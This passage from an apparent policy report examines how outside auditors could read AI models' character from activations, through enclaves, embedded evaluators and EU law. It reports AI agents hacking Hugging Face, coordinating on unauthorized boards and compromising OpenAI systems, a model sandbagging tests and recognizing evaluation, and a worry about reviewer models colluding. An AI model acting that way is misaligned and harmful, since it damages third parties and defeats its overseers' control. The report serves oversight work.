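A limit on the number of directions prevents both leaks. Fifty directions would be enough to audit fifty traits, and in a model with 5,120 activations per layer, such as Qwen 3 32B, they would expose about 1% of the dimensions of any reply. Carlini and colleagues considered a similar limit for public APIs and pointed out that the provider would have to track every user's queries and catch people who spread them over several accounts. That would be much easier with a few known auditors.

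This design requires the auditor to trust the developer more than the first one does. A dishonest developer could ask a judge model to rate the text and return its ratings as projections, and an auditor who receives only single numbers would have few ways to notice.

### A secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected environment on a processor that encrypts its contents in memory so that even the company operating the machine can't read them. The chip signs a hash, or fingerprint, of the software it is running, using a key derived from secret numbers put in the chip at the factory. In a check called attestation, anyone can verify the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they expected.

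Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use an enclave to keep secrets from each other:

1. One party starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other special privileges.
2. Both parties request the signed fingerprint and check it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions to develop against.
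4. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the test and the code that scores it.
5. Each party reviews and approves the other's code. A party can redact part of its code if the hidden part calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. The enclave runs the code and releases the results to whichever party they agreed on.

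OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, first tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the parties spent the rest of the time drawing up and approving the computation. The outside researcher could see the model's full architecture, but the team suggested that NNsight might be used to hide it in future. NNsight would also suit a character audit because it is a tool for reading activations.

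*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot that used Google DeepMind's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI tested the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the model with its own prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

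The pilot required more trust than the term "double-blind" suggests, because AVERI had to rely partly on Google to keep its prompts secret from Google. An enclave's guarantee normally holds unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. Here the cloud provider, Google, also owned the model, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Google also decided that rebuilding Gemini's software from open-source parts would take too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it couldn't inspect. Trask and colleagues disclose both points. The setup still protects the prompts far better than an ordinary API, which receives them in plain text.

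Nobody read activations in either pilot. To do so, the auditor's code would have to record a layer's activations inside the enclave and release averages or scores. Encryption doesn't limit what those numbers contain. Any list of approved functions would include multiplication and addition, and hidden code could use them to copy some of the weights into its results. The developer would therefore need to limit the size of the output as well as inspect the code. With that limit, an enclave suits a character audit better than the two interfaces, because the auditor can derive directions freely and keep the test conversations secret.

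Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, a figure from earlier work at Nvidia. They don't give a price for the Gemini pilot, but say the main bottleneck was the human work of legal agreements and code review. Development has cost much more than the computing. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a grant of $10,943,400 over two years from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

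Model size is a harder problem. The Gemini pilot ran on a single Nvidia H100, while the largest models need dozens of GPUs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that enclaves for evaluation were one to four years away. It said that extending them to many chips might not be too difficult, but that they might need new chips and it was unclear how well they would resist attack. The 2024 team noted that the timing of messages between GPUs could leak information about a model.

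Commercial demand may solve some of this. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing enclave-based privacy for its users' prompts, after both it and Anthropic published papers on the idea. But Miller describes a recent investigation in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. The reseller OpenRouter disconnected three providers, one of which apparently runs models only in enclaves. This suggests that an auditor should check the whole path a prompt takes, though it doesn't show that the hardware failed.

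### Working on the developer's premises

The auditor could instead work at the developer's offices, running experiments on a company machine with the same tools as the staff. The raw activations would never leave the building, so the auditor could look at every layer and follow up anything odd on the same day. Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site work for this kind of evaluation but considered it unfeasible in March 2025. According to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), leading companies have since committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, though the terms vary.

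The developer's main worry here is what visitors learn, since an auditor who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, including personnel screening, escorts, rooms for reading documents, accounts that expire automatically and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices. They also suggest giving each person only the access their job requires. An audit team could do this by having one member handle activations and another read the developer's documents.

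An on-site auditor still depends on the developer's machines and software to show accurately what the model is doing, and the developer can watch the tests. But faking a working system for weeks while an expert asks unplanned questions would be much harder than faking a file of scores.

### A protocol that the developer runs

The least intrusive design needs no new interface: the auditor writes down the prompts, filter, layer and formula, and the developer runs everything and returns the results. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a more formal version built on OpenMined's software, in which a researcher proposes questions, the model's owner approves them, and the researcher receives only the answers.

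This could produce a good readout if the developer were honest and the protocol were right the first time. Protocols seldom are, because the best layer and steering strength differ between models. The auditor would have to go back to the developer's staff for every correction, unless the original request covered several layers and strengths.

The auditor learns almost nothing confidential, but the developer sees the entire test in advance. The developer could also run the protocol several times and report the best result, or leave out the replies that scored badly. The auditor can reduce this risk by publishing the protocol before the run and requiring a score for every prompt, including some duplicates and some with known answers. In one existing case, the evaluator received even less information. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI assured the evaluation group METR that METR's findings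 did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, an assurance that came without numbers for METR to examine.

### How much the leaks matter

The amount of data a developer sends out limits how much of a model an auditor could steal. At two bytes per number, the weights of Qwen 3 32B fill about 64 gigabytes. A trait direction requires two averaged lists of 5,120 numbers, or about 20 kilobytes in total. That is roughly three million times smaller than the weights, too small to hide a useful share of them. Raw activations can be much larger. For the 1,200 replies behind a single role in the Assistant Axis, at 500 tokens each, the activations from all 64 layers would come to about 390 gigabytes, six times the size of the model. An auditor couldn't simply unpack the weights from these activations, but the size of the data would no longer rule out stealing them.

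Design secrets such as a model's width are easier to extract but less valuable. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning a model's last layer. Information about training data and methods would probably be more useful to competitors, but a character readout doesn't require it. Confidentiality agreements seem adequate to protect the width.

User data needs stricter protection, because the original text can be recovered from activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, for the usual type of language model, different prompts almost surely produce different activations, and presents an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) recommends treating last-layer activations and the original text as equally sensitive. Adding noise could make recovery harder but would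 also make the activations less useful. Even output probabilities can reveal a hidden prompt. According to *Language Model Inversion* (2023), the only foolproof protection is to return only text and always pick the most probable token.

Reconstructing a prompt from activations usually requires access to the model too. But an auditor with an activation interface could guess the text, submit the guess and compare the results. The easiest way to protect users is therefore to run the audit on conversations that the auditor has written or that users have agreed to share. This limits the use of real conversations, and replaying those is one of the better ways to avoid evaluation awareness. For private conversations, the developer could return only averages over many replies, which should reveal much less than the activations of single tokens. The proofs don't cover averages, though, so someone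 should test this before relying on it. A developer that wants to keep its system prompt secret has the same problem, because activations taken under that prompt carry information about it.

Average activations, a capped number of scores and steered text are together enough to read a model's character, and they would expose little of the model. Raw activations from many layers carry a real risk of model theft, so they should stay in an enclave or on the developer's premises.

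### Where a readout falls in Charnock's access levels

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. Access Level 1 (AL1) gives black-box access and minimal information about the model, AL2 gives grey-box access and substantial information, and AL3 gives white-box access and comprehensive information. They believe the levels correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They did not design the levels for character audits, but each step of such an audit fits one of them.

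| Step in a character audit | Lowest level that includes it |
|---|---|
| Prompting the model and reading its replies and raw reasoning | AL1 |
| Collecting examples of a trait from a version without safety training | AL1 |
| Reading the system prompt and the model specification | AL1 |
| Scoring a questionnaire from token probabilities | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning a version that shows the trait | AL2 |
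| Deriving a trait direction | AL3 |
| Scoring replies along the direction | AL3 |
| Steering | AL3 |
| Searching the training data for questionnaire items | AL3 |

Charnock and colleagues treat activations inconsistently in their levels. They class observing activations as grey-box access, but leave them out of AL2, the grey-box level. Activations first appear at AL3, together with gradients and fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator chooses. A developer could therefore provide everything in AL2, which they call "clearly within reach", without letting an auditor read activations.

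That placement makes sense for unrestricted activations but seems too strict for averages and scores. AL2 already lets evaluators fine-tune the model on any data they like, which could remove its safety training and is far more dangerous than sharing two averaged lists of activations. Charnock and colleagues say companies don't have to offer the same level in every respect, so a developer could combine AL2 with averages from a few layers.

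A January 2026 paper reported that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. It proposes at least 20 business days for AL1 and AL2 and more for AL3, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, an auditor could probably score replies along directions that someone had already tested, but would struggle to derive new ones and check what they measure.

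### Equal access for inside and outside evaluators

Apollo Research and AVERI propose that outside evaluators receive access functionally equivalent to what a company's own evaluations relied on, unless the company shows that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. They argue that this should include steering. Anthropic suppressed its models' internal representations of being tested and observed some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour, so under the proposal its outside evaluators should be able to run the model in the same way.

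Apollo and AVERI wrote the rule for tests of whether a model might escape human control, but it would suit character audits too. A developer that publishes an honesty score from its model's activations has already built the tools and decided the measurement is worth taking. An outsider without equivalent access can't check whether the score would hold at a different layer or with different prompts. The rule also covers new methods without anyone having to list them in advance.

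One objection to the rule of equal access is that it rewards developers for not studying their models' activations. A company that never reads them would not have to give outsiders any access, while one that does would have to extend outsiders' access with every new method. Apollo and AVERI partly avoid this problem by also recommending a minimum level of access, including activations, raw reasoning and fine-tuning, regardless of what the company did. The rule then matters mainly for tools beyond that minimum.

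Another objection is security, because each outside organization with the same access as employees adds people and systems that could leak. Employees work on monitored machines, and the company can fire them for breaking their contracts. Charnock and colleagues also note that companies may lack staff to set up and supervise the safeguards. The phrase "functionally equivalent" allows for safer access, because an outsider can repeat a readout through an enclave or a scoring interface without an employee's account. But a reluctant company could also use the phrase to argue that its alternative is good enough, and Apollo and AVERI don't say who would settle the dispute.

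Even with equal access, outsiders may not match the results of employees, who know the model's history and can spend months with it. In the AuditBench experiments, internal tools sometimes made an auditing agent less successful. An outsider who spent a week using a developer's tools might therefore find less than one who spent it talking to the model. Outsiders who used only the developer's tools might also repeat the developer's mistakes. In a character audit, they should be able to choose their own traits, prompts and layers, including ones the developer never tried.

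## Which outside evaluators have been let inside, and on what terms?

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outside evaluators work on their premises with some of the access their own staff have. The industry calls these people embedded evaluators or embedded assessors. Among the agreements with known terms, only Goodfire's clearly includes access to a model's internals, and Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. None of the agreements has model character as its stated subject.

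### Tests shortly before release

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, says that until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release.

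In August 2025, Apollo Research reported on 26 evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5, and the next month it reported on a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It found evidence that the snapshot deliberately underperformed on some tests and was strongly aware of being evaluated. But Apollo had less than a week and no white-box access, so it could not use steering to suppress that awareness and see what changed.

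Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint is not enough. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures and monitoring as on the model, and models increasingly recognize tests. Only test recognition is a serious problem for a character audit, because the public interacts with the finished model. Evaluators who tested the final checkpoint had the right model but too little time and access.

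### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. They coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. Three outside researchers then went to OpenAI's offices to study what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, on contract to METR. They spent six days there, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to review more data and run more experiments.

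Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the team to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Redwood Research explains that the agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. The team could not investigate the agents' use of unauthorized message boards in training since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

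Within those limits, the researchers were able to publish a 91-page report. They state that, apart from what the report points out, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that the team had to use AI to analyse the transcripts, and that the AI was the same model behind some of the bad behaviour. The commenter said this might be acceptable for now but would fail badly if the model were conspiring with the agents it was reviewing.

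Terms like these would not work for a character audit. These researchers had one week of records centred on one incident, so they could describe how the agents behaved during the attack but not whether the agents usually behaved that way.

### The pledges of September 2026

The details of the attack alarmed the AI field, and both companies soon promised outsiders much more access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether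 or not others followed.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it, the accord is weaker than Amodei's or Altman's pledge, because a company could keep it by hiring an auditor who never sees anything internal.

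The companies also promised that evaluators could publish freely. Amodei wanted them to report key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies privately sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, so they discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Another person, with knowledge of past dealings, told Reuters that the information labs most want to protect can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk.

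### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the six-person team with company equipment and workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the team's access to internal tools and systems as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team.

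It is unclear whether this access includes activations. Anthropic's staff already use interpretability tools when they review audit transcripts, so the company could let METR do the same without building anything new. But a risk assessment team may work mostly from documents, test results and interviews, in which case giving METR the same tools would not let it read a model's character from activations.

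*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require redactions. The company also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic gives METR more access and broader publication rights than its other evaluators.

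### Four evaluators at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the organizations work on site, within an agreed scope and under rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. OpenAI's list of what it will provide for the first stage, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes selected models and training checkpoints (some unreleased), training data, evaluation results, monitoring records, and the tools and computing power for Apollo's own tests. Apollo will publish two reports, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI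 declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It can sample replies from relevant checkpoints and read records from training and evaluation. It sets its own priorities within the limits of that run and the agreed access.

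Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any agreement. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly). Its staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many past transcripts. Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

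Goodfire will use its own software to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but it will also publish some of them.

The table compares the terms of the five agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
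| **Who takes part** | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff | Interpretability researchers | METR staff | Transluce staff whom OpenAI approves |
| **Length** | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| **Models and checkpoints** | Unclear | Selected public and unreleased models, and training checkpoints | Training runs | Relevant checkpoints from one large training run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |
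| **Activations** | Unclear | Not on OpenAI's list of what it will provide | Yes | Not on OpenAI's list of what it will provide | Not in the published terms |
| **Who chooses the questions** | Unclear; Amodei's pledge describes a broad role | The agreement sets four claims to assess | The agreement sets the aim of helping OpenAI monitor and debug training | METR, within the chosen run and agreed access | The agreement sets the subject, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
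| **Who may redact** | Anthropic | OpenAI, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI; Transluce also can't publish results on internal-only models |
| **Who pays** | METR takes no money from AI companies; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Unclear; OpenAI provides tools and compute | Unclear | METR takes no money from AI companies | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers compute, devices and workspace |

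### How close the agreements come to a character audit

Transluce's work is the closest in subject, since it covers deception and manipulation, which are failures of honesty. But Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests of these behaviours, and under the published terms it gets transcripts and raw reasoning, not activations. It could find that a test misses a common kind of deception without ever scoring a model's honesty.

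Goodfire's methods come closest to those needed for a character audit from activations. Someone who monitors a training run through a model's internals could also measure character traits with little extra work, since a trait's direction in the activations can stay usable from one checkpoint to the next, as it did in OLMo. But OpenAI's researchers would see the results first. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

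At OpenAI, the evaluator with confirmed access to internals works mainly for the developer, while those whose main product is a public report have no confirmed access to activations. OpenAI could close this gap by letting Apollo, METR or Transluce request readings through Goodfire's tools. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and has promised to report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. If it requested activations, the public would therefore learn whether OpenAI agreed.

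Even without activations, METR and Apollo could find out when a trait such as flattery increased during training. Both have access to training checkpoints, so they could give each one the same balanced questionnaire or set of conversations. Outsiders can't do this because they see only the versions that OpenAI releases.

### What GovAI and Apollo recommend

GovAI's paper, whose authors include Charnock, Tlaie and Casper, argues that developers should start hosting embedded assessments now. It recommends that the assessments cover at least how the developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. A character audit would fall under alignment. The paper also calls for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising concerns.

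Amodei's pledge of ongoing access meets the standard of continuity. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce don't, because developers replace their models every few months and an evaluator who leaves after six weeks can't check whether the next model has the same character. Transluce's agreement is stronger on raising concerns. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted report.

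Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* proposes that outsiders embedded at a developer carry out "training-run assessments", which examine how a model changed during the later stages of training. An assessor could look at intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and example data used in training, the reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo designed these assessments to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. They would also suit audits of character, because an assessor who saw flattery rise at one checkpoint could check whether the reward at that stage favoured flattering replies. Someone who tested only the final model could measure the flattery but would have to guess where it came from.

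Apollo Research also wants "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly what conditions it worked under. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. A developer can easily grant it, and it would let a character auditor disclose what access each score was based on.

### Are the evaluators independent enough?

Critics of OpenAI's agreements object mainly to how little the evaluators can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI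 before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

This would affect a character readout because a researcher who has worked on a model for months will know which layers and directions failed and why. An evaluator who could not talk to that person might spend weeks repeating the failures. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

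Gyges criticizes METR's role at Anthropic, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under that standard.

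The evaluators' rules deal with financial conflicts of interest better than with friendships. METR relies on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Apollo Research's *Our norms* bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. These rules don't stop an evaluator from going easy on a friend. METR promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove, so readers can at least take it into account.

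METR has conceded much of the point about authority. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* states that METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Amodei made the comparison with bank supervisors. A regulator can send a supervisor into a bank without the bank's consent, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Such an evaluator could lose its access after a harsh report, and may soften its language without being asked. Only a law could fully remove that dependence, and some bills in the US Congress would put government evaluators inside the companies.

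Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, offers a different defence in her personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She accepts that other scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult questions. Evaluators should instead publish enough evidence for readers to reach their own conclusions, which would also expose evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly. Her own team fell a little short of this standard in the Hugging Face report, which described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

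Redactions can easily undermine this defence, as a later report shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR was allowed to disclose this, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know how much is missing, but they still have to rely on METR's judgement, which is what Cotra wanted to avoid.

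A character audit should suffer less from redaction. Anthropic said its redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. An honesty score, its formula and the conversations behind it would help a competitor very little, so a developer would struggle to justify redacting the prompts or scores on these grounds. Details of the model's layers might be more sensitive, but an evaluator could leave out the model's width and still publish enough for readers to judge the method.

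### What a small team leaves undone

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Deep access makes tests harder to repeat, because nobody outside the company can rerun them. It also leaves the work to very few people. METR's website lists 25 technical staff besides its leadership, so a team of six at Anthropic is equivalent to about a quarter of them. METR has also agreed to work at OpenAI.

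A team of six can't cover the range of people who use a chatbot. They will speak only a few languages, and a trait direction derived in English may not fit the others. They will also test only some of the situations where a model's character might change. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe reliably caught one test model's lie only when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. An embedded team might not think to pose as one, but thousands of outsiders with ordinary accounts would include some enterprise customers.

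Simple arithmetic shows when numbers can make up for depth. Suppose an embedded team has a 60% chance of noticing a particular flaw in a model's character, while an outside group using the public interface has only a 10% chance. If *k* outside groups work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − (1 − 0.1)ᵏ

Nine groups together would have a 61% chance of finding the flaw, about the same as the embedded team, and thirty would have a 96% chance. These figures hold only if the groups work in different ways. Thirty groups that all used the same personality inventory would probably all make the same mistake. And if the flaw leaves no trace in the model's text, as with unstated awareness of being tested, no number of groups would find it.

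The embedded team is therefore best placed to study what outsiders can't access, such as activations, checkpoints and unreleased models. Outsiders can search much more widely for conversations in which a model flatters or deceives, and rerun their tests after every update. They could also send the embedded team conversations in which a model seemed dishonest, and the team could check whether the model's activations resemble those seen during known lies.

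Some of this may already be possible at OpenAI, where Transluce can run some of its own tools and evaluations on the models available to it. Transluce says embedded assessments do not replace other forms of public transparency, and it plans to keep supporting efforts to widen access for other researchers. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not yet settled the details.

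## What access can governments demand for an audit of character?

Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in voluntarily, on agreed terms, but a government can require access by law. The European Union has gone furthest, with rules that let officials demand enough access to read a model's activations, though only to check compliance with the law or to investigate large-scale risks. American and British officials mostly rely on the access companies volunteer. China requires developers to test their chatbots' political and social values before launch, but the tests examine written answers to questions rather than activations.

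### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. *Article 92* of the Act lets the office evaluate a model directly to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the documents it has already requested aren't enough to tell. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

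For either purpose, the Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code alone would not allow a character readout, because it doesn't contain the model's weights. "Technical means" could cover activations, but a developer might have disputed that.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for internal access, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and more if the evaluation needs it. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

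The word "activations" does not appear in the legal text. But a model's activations are part of its state while it processes text, so "inspect" should cover recording them and "modify" should cover steering. A developer could argue that "system state" means something narrower, such as the files an AI agent is working on. In that case, the Commission could request the weights and record the activations itself.

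Two smaller provisions would also help a character audit. The Commission can make the developer stop logging the Commission's tests, which would help keep the prompts secret. It can also set minimum speeds. Lu and colleagues needed about 330,000 replies per model for the Assistant Axis. Collecting that many would take an auditor about nine hours at ten replies a second, but 38 days at one reply every ten seconds.

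A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The main limit is that the access has to suit the objectives of the evaluation, and the Commission has to state its reasons. An honesty readout would fit an investigation into whether a model might deceive its overseers, and a readout of flattery might fit one into manipulation. The Commission would probably find it hard to justify measuring a model's warmth or sense of humour. The Act's duties also apply to models on the EU market, so the Commission would probably struggle to get access to a model that a company uses only internally.

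The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but embedded evaluators, who have the most practice at this work, will face the most questions about their independence.

If the Commission used a readout to support a fine, the developer would have a right to see the evidence and at least 21 days to respond. This could expose the test conversations, which the developer might then use in training. The regulation reduces this risk by giving the full file only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who can't pass it to the developer. The developer receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. A careful auditor would still plan to write new test conversations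 after any case.

The Commission may not need to run a readout if the developer already has one. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can first request documents, and that developers can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers. The office could ask for an existing honesty score and the prompts, layer and filter used to produce it. This would take much less work than a new evaluation, but the office would be relying on the developer's measurement.

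Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access alone isn't enough because developers still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. A character readout involves many such choices. For example, a developer that tried twelve layers and reported only the one with the highest honesty score could give the Commission accurate figures and still mislead it. Martino Lena also mentions a proposal from Hungary to put EU safety teams inside the leading companies, where they could watch developers make these choices.

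### What the Code of Practice promises outside evaluators

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet their safety duties under the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

Appendix 3.4 of the Code lists activations, along with gradients and logits, among the things a developer should give the teams that evaluate its models, where appropriate. Appendix 3.5 covers independent outside evaluators, and readers disagree about whether they should get the same things. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the two appendices together and includes activations in what outside evaluators should receive. Charnock and colleagues say these evaluators are entitled to "appropriate" access,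 which could mean anything from AL1 to AL3.

Either reading leaves the developer considerable discretion, because the developer first decides what is appropriate or adequate. A developer can also skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has made a reasonable effort to find qualified evaluators and failed. An outside auditor who wanted activations could cite the Code in negotiations, but only the AI Office could enforce it.

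The Code also covers only some traits. Apollo Research points out that the Code requires developers to run state-of-the-art evaluations for loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down a model. It also lists harmful manipulation as a risk. Developers therefore have to look for deception and manipulation, but they could meet the Code without measuring most of what users would call a model's character.

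### Voluntary testing in the United States

No American federal law gives officials a general right to test a model before release, but an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the framework gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has handled the government's voluntary testing, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

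It isn't publicly known whether this access includes activations. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Companies may also be under more pressure to agree than the word "voluntary" suggests. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. The research institute LawAI criticizes this as a heavy-handed use of powers designed for other purposes, with no due process for the company. Developers that saw this happen may find it hard to refuse a request for activations. The government still has no clear right to them, and a company that thinks a request goes too far has no clear rules to cite.

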